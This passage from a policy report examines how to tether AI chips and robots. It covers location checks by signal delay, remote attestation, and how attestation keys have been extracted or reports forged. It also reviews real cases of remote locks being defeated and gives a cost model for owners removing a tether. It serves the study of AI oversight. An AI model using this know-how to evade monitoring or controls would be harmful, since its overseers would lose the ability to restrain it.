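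Some Russian terminals regained service. One Russian channel said it knew of 200 that had been added to the list under the names of people in Ukraine, some of whom were paid. Ukraine's authorities said that Russians were also blackmailing the families of prisoners of war to register terminals. The list failed in these cases because it recorded a person's name and a terminal's number, and neither establishes who is holding the dish. SpaceX's control over its satellites was never in question. A Ukrainian hacker group exploited the demand for registration with a fake service, and said it had collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees.

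A network limit is the strongest of the three arrangements, since it worked within days against an opponent with strong reasons to resist. But it only affects devices that depend on the network, so a drone that flies by an on-board model or over another radio link can keep flying without Starlink. Its use also depends on who controls the network. The Insider recounts that Musk ordered Starlink shut down during Ukraine's own counteroffensive in the Kherson region in 2022, reportedly because he feared a Russian nuclear response.

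### How far away can a chip be?

Checking a satellite position against a map would be a poor way to find a smuggled AI chip, because a chip in a data centre has no view of the sky and the company operating it may want to hide its location. Researchers have instead suggested measuring how quickly the chip answers a message. No reply can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the sender.

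The check needs a server in a known place, which someone trustworthy runs, and a secret key inside the chip:

1. The server sends the chip a fresh nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer when the reply arrives and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

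Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The message has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × *t* km away by fibre. A radio signal travels through air at almost the full speed of light, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 × *t* km.

Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore, a little over 300 km away, gets a correctly signed reply from the chip in 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km of Singapore if the signal travels by fibre, or within 900 km on the cautious assumption that it travels at the full speed of light. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds even at that speed. So the chip is not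 in China, though it could be in Kuala Lumpur, Singapore or parts of Indonesia.

If the reply takes 25 milliseconds instead, the limit by fibre rises to 2,500 km, which includes Hainan. But the chip may not have moved. Cables rarely run straight, busy equipment delays messages, and the time the chip spends signing counts as distance too. A reply is therefore of little use unless it is quick enough to prove that the chip is near. A regulator would need servers close enough to honest data centres to get quick replies. It would need several servers to narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

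This relies far less on the owner's honesty than DJI's system does. The owner can delay a reply, which only makes the chip look further away, but can't make the reply travel faster than light. However, the check shows only that something holding the secret key was within range at that moment. If someone has extracted the key from the chip, the chip could be anywhere. Operating licences are also vulnerable to owners who attack their own hardware.

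### What a location check would change

Exporters currently have little information about a chip once it has left the warehouse. Ansari points out that US export controls are based on the assumption that someone can verify who is using a chip after the sale and detect its diversion through a third country, but the controls provide no way to do either. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips.

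The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, was meant to close this gap. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on the advanced chips that export controls cover. Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared destination. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional monitoring software that could help show where data-centre customers' chips were. An honest company with chips in several countries might well want this software, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

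A location check that owners can decline needs some penalty for not replying. A chip that never replies might be in a smuggler's warehouse, or in a secure data centre that its owner keeps off the internet. Regulators could treat a missing reply as a reason to inspect, or could tie the check to an operating licence, so that a chip soon stops working if it doesn't reply. The second option would turn the location check into a tether, with the usual trade-off over how long each licence lasts.

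If chips go missing, inspectors could look for the data centre that houses them. Ansari describes proposals to find undeclared data centres by their electricity use or by their heat in infrared images. Training a large model takes a lot of power for a long time. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But climate simulation and financial modelling also use computers heavily and could cause false alarms, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often this would happen.

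A chip that stays where it should can still serve someone who isn't supposed to have it. A customer in Shenzhen can rent time on a chip in Kuala Lumpur over the internet, and the chip will pass every location check. Only the company renting it out can do much about this, by verifying its customers' identities as banks do. Ansari thinks cloud providers could adopt such checks fairly soon, but if one provider turns a customer away, the customer can spread the work across several others.

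Location checks are even less useful for containing an AI model. They can help keep hardware out of a country, but they can't stop a model from leaving one. Moving 10,000 chips across a border takes trucks, warehouses and forged paperwork, whereas a 500-gigabyte model file can cross in under seven minutes on a 10-gigabit connection. A signed reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur also doesn't show which model the chip is running. That would require attestation, which is signed evidence of the software a device has loaded.

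## Proof of what a remote machine is running

A centre that renews a lease based only on a device's location, such as a chip in Kuala Lumpur or a robot reporting from its usual street, may be renewing it for unapproved software. Attestation is meant to let the centre check the software too, using evidence from the device's hardware.

### From a secret key to a signed report

Attestation relies on a *hash*, a short number that a computer calculates from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A centre can therefore check a 500-gigabyte model against the approved version by comparing 32 bytes. The hash of the software that a machine has loaded is called the machine's *measurement*.

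The exchange has five steps:

1. *Key.* In the factory, the chipmaker builds a secret key into the hardware and certifies the matching public key.
2. *Measurement.* When the machine starts, code that nobody can rewrite hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on.
3. *Challenge.* The centre sends the machine a fresh nonce.
4. *Report.* The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce together, with the built-in key or another key that the chipmaker has certified.
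5. *Check.* The centre confirms that the signature comes from a certified key, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the measurement is on its list of approved measurements.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, explains why measurement happens in layers. In its example, code in permanent memory measures the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's core. A tampered operating system could report false information about itself, but the bootloader records the system's hash before the system starts.

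Many devices fold these hashes into a single value. If *M* is the value so far and *H* is the hash function, loading a program *p* changes *M* to *H*(*M*, *H*(*p*)). Each new value depends on the one before, so a program that loads late can add to the record but can't erase an earlier entry. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the centre has to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

The centre may also have to trust whoever does the checking. Birkholz and colleagues separate the *verifier*, which examines the report, from the *relying party*, which acts on the result. A centre can do both jobs itself, but if it uses a checking service run by the chipmaker or a cloud company, it also depends on that company's honesty and competence.

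### Tying a lease to the result

The simplest arrangement is to repeat the exchange at every renewal and grant a new lease only if the report passes. Each side needs its own nonce, the centre's to show that the report is fresh and the machine's to show that the lease is fresh. The centre also has to make sure that only the machine it checked can use the lease. To allow this, the measured software usually creates a new key pair and puts the public key in the signed report, so that the centre can encrypt its reply for that software alone.

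A centre can go further and withhold something the machine needs. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that stores its model on customers' devices in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only after attestation. A robot without the key has no usable model, so deleting a licence check from its software would achieve nothing. But the centre can't take back a key it has sent, so the arrangement works as a lease only if the approved software reliably erases the key and the decrypted weights when the lease ends.

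The same document describes a *watchdog*, a timer in protected hardware that restarts a device unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. It is meant to defeat malware that blocks updates, but it could also enforce a lease. Restarting a robot halfway down a staircase would raise the same problem as any other sudden stop.

Data-centre hardware already supports much of this through *confidential computing*, which runs software in an *enclave*, a protected environment that even the machine's operating system can't read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. A remote party checks evidence from the server's main processor and the AI chip, and the AI chip releases the session keys only after the check succeeds. Encryption also covers the links between AI chips in one system. As recently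 as April 2026, Ansari had called the lack of multi-chip support the central limitation, because the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips. A report on one multi-chip system still covers far fewer chips than a run of that size uses.

Speed is a minor obstacle. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting traffic between the main processor and the AI chip slows a model with eight billion parameters by under 7%, and one with 70 billion by almost nothing.

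### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves only that a holder of the key signed the measurement after the centre sent its nonce. If the reply took two seconds, the signature is at most two seconds old. The measurement may be much older, because it describes what the machine loaded when it last started, perhaps three weeks ago. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) carefully describes a passing report as evidence that the system "was launched with the approved software state".

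After launch, an intruder might exploit a bug and change what a program does in memory while the file on disk stays the same. The centre could demand a restart and a new measurement, but hashing a 500-gigabyte model at two gigabytes a second takes more than four minutes, and the result would again show only what was loaded at startup.

Researchers are therefore trying to produce evidence about programs while they run. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards *control-flow attestation*, which is evidence of the path a program takes through its instructions, for software split between a main processor and a graphics chip. This might reveal that an intruder had diverted the program. It would probably reveal little about an AI model's behaviour, because a neural network carries out much the same sequence of instructions, with different numbers, whether its answer is harmless or harmful.

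A report from one machine also contains no information about any other. If somebody has already copied the weights, the copy may be running on a computer that never requests a lease. *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats protection against covert copying, or *anti-cloning*, as a separate guarantee. Even perfect anti-cloning could only stop copies from leaving the protected environment. The centre's operators would also need to know that the weights had never been outside that environment, which is impossible for a published model and hard to establish for one that its developer trained on ordinary servers.

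### An approved model that misbehaves

Attestation can confirm that a machine is running approved software, but it can't detect flaws in that software. Suppose a regulator approves a model for warehouse robots, adds its measurement to the list, and learns three months later that the model sometimes fails to notice people who are kneeling. Every robot will have correctly passed every check, because each was running exactly the software the regulator had approved. Attestation would not have helped with Fable 5 either. It could have confirmed that Anthropic's servers were running the released version, but Amazon's researchers had bypassed that version's safeguards.

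Attestation becomes useful once the regulator knows about the fault. If the regulator removes the faulty model's measurement from the list, each robot running that model fails its next renewal, while robots with other models keep working. Petrie's chip licences can't be this selective.

Checking what a remote machine is running works only with a list of approved measurements. A list of banned ones would be almost useless, since changing one number in a trillion gives a model a new hash. But an approved list also blocks every harmless change until somebody reviews it. If a supplier has 40 customers who each adapt the model to their own warehouse, the list needs 40 entries, and another 40 after the next update.

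Agents are harder still, because their behaviour depends on much more than their weights. Two copies of the same model, one instructed to sort invoices and the other to break into a network, can have the same measurement. The centre could insist on measuring the standing instructions too, but it can't approve in advance every email and web page an agent will read.

### An approved robot with altered sensors

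Suppose a repair shop replaces a delivery robot's front camera and leaves the bracket turned by five degrees. The robot still passes attestation because its software hasn't changed, but it misjudges the position of a pedestrian ten metres away by almost 90 centimetres.

Separate attestation for each part would help detect some alterations. Birkholz and colleagues describe a *composite device*, in which several components each produce evidence and one of them passes it all to the verifier. A camera with its own key could show that it was an approved type with approved firmware, so the centre would notice an unapproved replacement, but not an approved camera on a crooked bracket.

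Some facts are unavailable to the device. *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements* (Richardson, 2025) gives the example of a network router, which may be unable to detect the colour of its case or its position in a cabinet. Somebody else has to supply that information, possibly after inspecting the device in person. Before renewing the robot's lease, a centre could require a yearly inspection or a short drive past markers in known positions. That would catch the crooked bracket, but only if the test came after the repair.

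Published work on robots is less mature than the products for data centres. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers small drones, describes remote attestation as a way to prove that software is intact, but leaves lightweight protocols and fleet-wide integrity checks to future research. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (September 2026) combined hardware attestation with a watermark in the timing of network packets. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (October 2026) studied vehicles that communicate with roadside equipment. Delays matter more for these vehicles than for a server, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres during a one-second check. It therefore can't stop to attest before each decision.

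### When the signing key gets out

All of this assumes that the secret key stays inside the hardware, and since 2018 researchers have repeatedly shown that it may not. Ansari calls the history of SGX, an older Intel enclave, cautionary. Foreshadow in 2018 and SGAxe in 2020 exposed keys that Intel's enclaves used to sign their reports, and Plundervolt in 2019 let an attacker corrupt computations inside an enclave. Each attack required only software access to the machine, and Intel responded with updates.

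Three academic findings in September and October 2025 were harder to repair because they exploited physical access:

- *Battering RAM* threatened both the secrecy and the integrity of work in AMD's enclaves, and needed privileged access to the server as well as physical access to its motherboard. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) said the company planned no fix, because the attack lay outside the threats that the product was designed to resist.
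- *WireTap* allowed people with physical access to a server to forge attestation reports from SGX. According to The Hacker News (2025), Intel also considered this outside its promises, and the advice to customers was to keep servers in physically secure places.
- *TEE.fail* extended the problem to newer Intel and AMD processors, again with physical access, and to Nvidia's AI chips, whose attestation depends on those processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's position unchanged, while Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that AMD planned no fix and that Nvidia had acknowledged the issue.

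Keeping machines up to date would not have helped. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that they obtained some attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer whose company uses enclaves, describes how the researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements that passed Intel's check at the highest level of trust. A centre's list of approved measurements would have excluded that report, but anyone able to forge it could also forge one with approved measurements. The same post puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000, which is a low barrier for premise 4 to depend on.

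The damage from a leaked key depends on what the centre sends in return for a report. If it sends only permission to run, and allows each key one lease at a time, it can limit what an attacker obtains with any one leaked key. If it sends the decryption key for a model, a single false report may be enough to lose control of the weights permanently.

Attackers don't always need physical access, even now. According to Tom's Hardware, an attack called Fabricked, presented in a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, let a malicious cloud host read and alter supposedly protected memory on AMD servers and forge their attestation reports without touching the hardware. This undermines confidential computing more directly than the 2025 findings, because customers are paying for protection from the host.

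### Repairs that have worked

Makers handle flaws reasonably well when an update can fix them. Once the maker releases the update, later reports include a version number that shows whether a machine has installed it. The maker then issues new certificates for updated machines and marks older versions as out of date, so that a centre can refuse machines still running them. If someone discovers that a particular key has leaked, the maker can revoke its certificate, and reports signed with that key will no longer pass.

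Intel used part of this procedure in 2026. On 31 March a researcher announced that he had extracted a key from one of its older, low-cost processors. Intel (2026) replied that he had physical access to machines without its latest protections, that the problem affected SGX on only one family of chips, and that it would update its attestation service for that family. A centre that relies on the service's results can then treat those chips differently without rejecting all Intel machines.

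AMD has likewise released fixes for a flaw that let a malicious host interfere with a protected program, according to its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. In December 2025 it also issued updates for a weakness that required physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* notes that such attacks are outside the product's stated protection. A maker may therefore still be able to repair an "out of scope" weakness, even though it hasn't promised customers that it will. For TEE.fail, however, the forum post argues that no update can remove the weakness and that it will last as long as the hardware does.

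The remaining defence for those machines is physical security. According to the forum post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. An outsider would have to get past these controls, tamper with a working server and leave unnoticed. The post also reviews blockchain networks that had relied on enclaves. Every network that published a response to the 2025 findings either already had extra controls on who could operate a machine or added them afterwards, and none said it would keep admitting anyone with a valid report.

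A report from the hardware doesn't establish that the machine is in a guarded building, though. According to the post, a standard report from one of Google's Intel-based confidential machines looked just like one from the engineer's own basement. Amazon and Microsoft already add their own signatures, which tie a machine to their cloud. Intel wants any operator to be able to do this. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a separate signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The centre would read it alongside the attestation report and could reject machines whose owners it didn't trust.

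Each statement has an expiry date because the scheme has no built-in way to cancel one early. The recommended periods are short, but Intel's tool defaults to five years, which is a long time for a server that someone might sell or steal. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's support forum, announced a first version of the tool that extracts machines' identity numbers but doesn't yet sign anything.

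### Why custody matters more for robots

Makers have understandable reasons for excluding physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that enclaves are designed to resist software attacks, such as those from a hacked operating system, and that the commercial products are in effect collaborations in which a chipmaker supplies the enclave and a cloud company runs the machines. Stronger protection can also make a server less reliable. Intel (2026) describes an option that detects changes to data in memory by storing a short check value with each small block, but these values take up space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes. An attacker with a laboratory can also buy better tools every year, while the chip does not change after it leaves the factory.

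This division of labour is sensible for a rack in a guarded building. The chipmaker deals with software attacks, the cloud company deals with intruders, and a customer who trusts both gets fairly good evidence of what the machine is running. The arrangement is weakest against the cloud company's own staff, or a government that can give the company orders. Guards do not protect against legal demands such as US national security letters, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. According to the forum post, US authorities issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

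Guards are also little help when the building's owner is the party that the centre wants to restrain. If two countries agreed to limit AI training, each would rely on reports from data centres guarded by the other. Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and a version that could resist a government with physical access. He argues for hardware that reveals tampering to inspectors, as nuclear safeguards do, rather than a search for hardware that nobody can tamper with. Baker and colleagues would add evidence from people, including staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, because they expect that the technical measures could still be circumvented unless there is substantial further research.

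A robot kept by its owner has none of the protection that makers assume. The owner has a reason to alter it and may be alone with it every night. Robots also tend to use small embedded processors, and Ansari warns against assuming that security designed for data centres will work on them. He cites systematic tests of enclaves on embedded devices that still found design flaws and crashes. A centre that accepts such a robot's report without further checks is relying on protection that Intel and AMD do not promise for their servers.

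Some designs make this less serious. Each robot can have its own key, so that a leak from one doesn't compromise the rest, and the maker can keep its most valuable model on its own servers and put a weaker one on the robot. Whether the operator keeps the robot or sells it may matter more than either measure. A driverless taxi that returns every night to its operator's depot, where staff can inspect its seals and test its cameras, has security closer to that of the guarded rack. Once a customer has bought a robot and taken it home, its maker might not see it again until it breaks down.

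## When owners repair around a remote lock, and when the lock holds

A robot kept by its buyer is a hard test of premise 4, which holds that the people who have the machine cannot remove or replace the tether at a price they would pay. Few people have yet had reason to try this on an AI system, but thieves and owners have been trying to get around locks on phones, farm machinery, trains and toy robots for more than a decade. In the best-known cases, owners usually succeeded and thieves usually failed.

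### Twenty-seven machines from Melitopol

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops stripped a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine, of 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million. Fylyppov and Lister reported the theft for CNN in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. The machines included combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. Some machines went to a nearby village, and others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where their satellite positioning showed they had been taken. The thieves could not start the harvesters there because someone had locked them remotely.

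The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* noted that the reports didn't identify the person or company that disabled the tractors. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose equipment was also stolen, said that a remote lock was keeping the machines from working.

The evidence is thin, because the story of the failed start comes from one unnamed contact in Melitopol and concerns only the harvesters that reached Chechnya, not all 27 machines. The contact also said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to bypass the lock, and could still make some money from spare parts if the consultants failed. DW reported that some experts who were told of the theft also thought the lock could be undone. Nobody seems to have established what became of the machines. The lock held for at least a few weeks, but it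 didn't return the machines to the dealer.

### Phones that thieves stopped wanting

Apple introduced Activation Lock with its iOS 7 phone software in September 2013. If a protected iPhone is erased, nobody can set it up again until Apple's servers verify the original owner's login. The phone needs to contact the servers only during set-up and otherwise works offline, so this tether is much looser than a lease. But a thief who wants to sell the phone in working order has to get through set-up.

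iPhone thefts fell quickly after Apple introduced Activation Lock in iOS 7. In June 2014, MacRumors' *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping Reduce iPhone Theft* (2014) reported that iPhone robberies had fallen 38% in San Francisco, 24% in London and 19% in New York. Apple then switched the lock on by default in iOS 8. By early 2015 the falls had reached 40% in San Francisco, 50% in London and 25% in New York, according to 9to5Mac's *Activation Lock has reduced iPhone theft by 25% in NY*.

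City totals alone are weak evidence, because street crime rises and falls for many reasons. Comparisons between phones are more useful. The Register's *Now not even muggers want your iPhone* (2015) reported that thefts of all smartphones in San Francisco fell by 27% between January 2013 and December 2014, while iPhone crime fell by 40%. Civil Service Quarterly's *Stop thief how data can help prevent mobile phone theft* (2014) reported that in London, over the 100 days after iOS 7 came out, the theft rate for Apple phones fell from roughly double Samsung's to about 50% higher, a fall of about a quarter relative to Samsung. Activation Lock can't explain the whole fall, because the same update also made a passcode the default.

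The improvement didn't last in London. The Metropolitan Police counted about 80,000 stolen phones there in 2024, up from about 64,000 in 2023. In October 2025 the force said it had broken up a network suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. These figures cover all makes of phone, and some thieves want an unlocked phone for its banking apps. But thieves can also sell the screen, camera and battery from a locked iPhone. The original lock may well have held on most of the phones that went abroad, but it didn't cover these parts. In 2024 Apple extended Activation Lock to major parts, so that a repaired phone can detect a component from a locked one.

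### Trains that stopped after a rival's overhaul

In 2022 a regional railway in south-west Poland needed to overhaul eleven Impuls trains built by the Polish company Newag. An independent workshop, SPS, won the tender, according to the railway news site RAILTARGET. After the overhaul the trains wouldn't start, and Newag declined to help. SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find the cause.

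Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the researchers found what looked like deliberate locks in the trains' software, with conditions that seemed chosen to stop a train after maintenance by an independent workshop. Some locks applied when the train's satellite position was within areas covering those workshops. One train, 31WE-015, stopped working on 21 November and 21 December each year and started working again on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021. Poland's Computer Emergency Response Team judged the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

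The researchers got the affected trains running again but left 31WE-015 alone. Repairing it would have required changing its software, and a train with changed software needs full recertification before it may legally run on public track. This safety rule kept the lock in place after its technical protection had failed to keep the researchers out. A similar rule might keep a tether in place on a driverless taxi, whose operator needs a permit, but it would matter much less to someone with a robot in a private yard.

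Newag denies putting any lock in the trains. In April 2024 it told Woźniak that its source code had no such function, and it had earlier suggested that competitors tampered with the software. Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025) calls the accusation an absurdity and a lie. Newag argues that maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business, so it has far more to gain from a reputation for reliable trains. That is a fair point about motive, but it doesn't explain why the trains stopped. A director of another railway told a parliamentary meeting that his company had 23 types of vehicle and had encountered the problem only with these trains.

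In 2024 Newag sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw, alleging defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). It sought almost six million zlotys, about €1.4 million. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, the judge rejected Newag's request to hold the trial in private. Poland's antitrust and law enforcement authorities had meanwhile opened inquiries (ROLLINGSTOCK Agency, *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*).

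If the researchers are right, these locks weren't tethers, because they worked without contact with the manufacturer. They are still relevant to premise 4, because a lease also relies on a check inside the machine, and a small team defeated such checks even though the manufacturer knew the vehicles far better than the team did.

### Robots whose makers closed

Moxie, a companion robot for children, depended much more heavily on its maker, Embodied, which ran the robot's conversations on cloud servers. Embodied ran out of money in late 2024. According to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*, some parents tried to save the service by offering to pay far higher subscription fees, and others suggested publishing the technology or even buying the company.

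A group of Embodied's former technical staff then wrote OpenMoxie, a program that replaces the company's servers and runs on an owner's own computer. Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release ‘Moxie’ Robots* reported that Embodied was helping by sending the robots a final update so that they could use the new server, and OSnews' *The Moxie child support robot gets new lease on life* reported that the company would publish all the source code. The old servers were due to close by 30 January 2025, and owners had to install the update before then, according to Robots-Blog's *Open-Source Robot pib wins German Design Award 2025*. Any robot that stayed switched off until the servers closed presumably missed the update. OpenMoxie was meant to provide only basic functions, and its early version relied on a hosted OpenAI model for conversation, so its users still depended partly on another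 company's servers.

Vector, a small desktop robot, took longer to become independent of company servers. Its maker, Anki, closed in 2019. Digital Dream Labs bought the business, kept the servers running for subscribers and later sold software for running a server at home. It also published some of its code, which volunteers used to build a free replacement server. Moxie's maker and Digital Dream Labs both helped the robots' owners, whereas Newag opposed the researchers who restored the Polish trains.

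### When removing a lock is lawful

The Polish suit depends partly on whether the researchers were allowed to study the software. In the Top System case, C-13/20, the EU's Court of Justice held that a lawful purchaser of a program may *decompile* it (translate it back into a form people can read) to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that the ruling doesn't protect the researchers, because they installed no modified software and so corrected no error. Woźniak finds this strained, because a train that won't move is broken in any ordinary sense and somebody had to understand the software to find out why. If the EU makes AI tethers compulsory, it will have to say whether a tether counts as a function that an owner may disable.

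Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids people to break a digital lock that controls access to copyrighted software, even on a machine they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Since 2015 these have covered the repair of vehicles, including tractors, and later rounds added household appliances, consumer devices and medical equipment. Another exemption covers video games that use a publisher's server to check whether a copy is genuine. If the publisher has shut down the server, players may bypass the check to keep playing. This comes close to a legal right to remove a tether once the central server it depends on has shut down.

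The exemptions are narrow, and they lapse unless somebody renews them. They cover breaking a lock but generally not selling tools to do it, so they are little help to an owner without the skill. Repair also means restoring a device to its original specifications, which include the tether if a robot was sold with one. An owner who removed the tether from a working robot would have trouble calling that a repair. The vehicle exemption is also no defence against other laws, such as those on road safety and pollution.

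State right-to-repair laws put duties on the manufacturer instead. In 2023 Colorado became the first state to require makers of farm equipment to supply owners and independent mechanics with parts, manuals and software tools. Oregon's 2024 law restricts *parts pairing*, in which a replacement part won't work fully until the maker approves it. Apple's lock on stolen components uses a related technique, so lawmakers who restrict pairing to help honest repairers may also weaken the protection against thieves.

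Deere, whose machines stopped in Chechnya, has also spent years in American courts over its control of machines that farmers bought lawfully. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Deere together with several states. According to the FTC, Deere made the only software tools that could perform every electronic repair on its equipment and gave them only to its dealers, so farmers waited longer and paid more for repairs.

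The parties filed a settlement on 8 July 2026. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Deere must offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers, on fair terms, for ten years. This includes future tools once more than half of its US dealer locations have them. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, explains that a tool that widespread is past the pilot stage and likely to affect competition. Deere admits no wrongdoing. The order takes legal effect only when the judge signs it, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. In late July, FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Deere & Company* still listed the case as pending.

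A separate class action by farmers is also close to ending. Arnold & Porter's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026) reported that Deere would pay $99 million to settle the claims of more than 200,000 farmers, an average of less than $500 each before legal fees. In August the judge gave the settlement an amended preliminary approval, and he will hold a fairness hearing on 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer and former lead plaintiff, objects that the sum is too small.

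### A compulsory tether on a tractor

The Deere order is relevant to AI because Deere also makes machines that work a field without a driver. The repair resources Deere must offer include the means of disabling and resetting "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" when a repair requires it. By 31 December 2026, Deere must also let people reprogram machines offline. Read literally, the order's wording covers a tether on a driverless tractor, because the tether is an electronic lock. An owner could therefore ask for the means to switch it off during a repair, perhaps where the centre cannot monitor it.

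Under a clause in the order, Deere needn't break any other law to comply. If Congress made tethers compulsory and forbade their removal, that prohibition would presumably override the order. A tether that Deere added voluntarily would have no such protection, and the same is probably true of tethers added by other makers with right-to-repair duties. Voluntary tethers on robots may therefore be legally weaker than their makers expect.

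The order still allows locks against thieves. The repair software checks who is using it and whether that person may see the particular machine's details, and Deere may require an independent mechanic to have the owner's consent. A thief in Chechnya should fail both checks. Such checks would do little for an AI tether, because the person it has to restrain may be the owner, who would pass them easily.

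Pollution controls are a better model. When those on a modern diesel engine fail, the machine may slow down or stop until someone fixes them. The order lets owners restart it, but only in connection with a repair. An AI tether could have a similar exception. A mechanic might get a short lease that lets a robot move slowly inside a workshop, and the normal lease would resume once the robot passes a check. The law would also need to name someone to run the centre if the maker goes bankrupt. Otherwise, even law-abiding customers of a failed start-up would have a strong reason to learn how to remove the tether.

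### What decides whether a lock survives

In all of these cases people had physical possession of the locked machine, so possession alone doesn't determine whether a lock holds. It does give people time and privacy, and it can let them defeat strong protection, as when researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated servers.

| Lock | Who held the machine | What the lock withheld | Outcome |
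|---|---|---|---|
| Deere machines from Melitopol | Thieves | Permission to start | Harvesters idle when last reported |
| Activation Lock | Thieves and their buyers | Apple's approval at set-up | Thefts fell at first; a trade in parts continued |
| Newag trains | Lawful operators | Permission to run, according to the researchers | Researchers restored them, except at least one |
| Moxie | Lawful owners | The robot's conversation | Replacement server, with the maker's help |
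| Vector | Lawful owners | Voice commands and other online functions | Replacement servers, with the successor's help |

Lawful possession seems to make it much easier to get around a remote lock. SPS could hire experts openly, have them work on a train in its own workshop, and ask a public body to review the findings. Moxie's owners could ask each other for help under their own names. Someone who steals a locked phone has to work in secret and then find a buyer who will accept a phone without a working login. The owner of a tethered AI system would have the same advantages as SPS, at least until a law took them away.

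Whether owners can repair around a lock also depends on whether anyone else can supply what it withholds. If the researchers are right, the trains already had everything they needed on board. Moxie had lost a service, but other companies sold something similar. Activation Lock is harder to get around because it depends on a record that Apple keeps and nobody else can change. A lease on a robot with its model on board resembles the lock on the trains, while a robot that relies on a hosted model is more like Moxie.

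Suppose that working out how to remove a lock costs *F*, applying the method to one machine costs *c*, and *n* owners share the first cost. Each owner pays *F*/*n* + *c*, and removal makes sense if the lock costs the owner more than that. If *F* is $500,000 and *c* is $50, both invented figures, an owner wouldn't spend $500,050 to free one household robot worth $1,000. If 10,000 owners share the work, each pays $100, and many would pay it. A railway with several idle trains might pay the whole sum alone.

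A designer can make a lock harder for owners to get around by giving every machine its own key, which leaves them less work to share. The American rule against selling circumvention tools is similarly meant to keep *n*, the number of owners sharing a workaround, small, but it works imperfectly. DW noted that some US farmers were getting around Deere's repair restrictions with pirated versions of its software from Ukraine, so they were benefiting from work done in another country.

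The designer can also make the lock less of a burden on honest owners, which may be cheaper. Moxie's owners did not object to its dependence on servers until those servers were about to close. If a tether goes unnoticed in normal use, allows repairs and has a successor ready to take over if the maker fails, most people have no reason to share in *F*. A few will still want to remove it because they want to do what it prevents.

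### One thousand free machines

*Deterrence* means making an act unattractive enough that most people don't attempt it. It works on averages, because a thief deciding whether to steal a phone considers what stolen phones usually sell for. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a working phone sells for $500, a locked one sells for $60 in parts, and a million phones have the lock.

| Share of locks that hold | Average value of a stolen phone | Phones without a working lock |
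|---|---|---|
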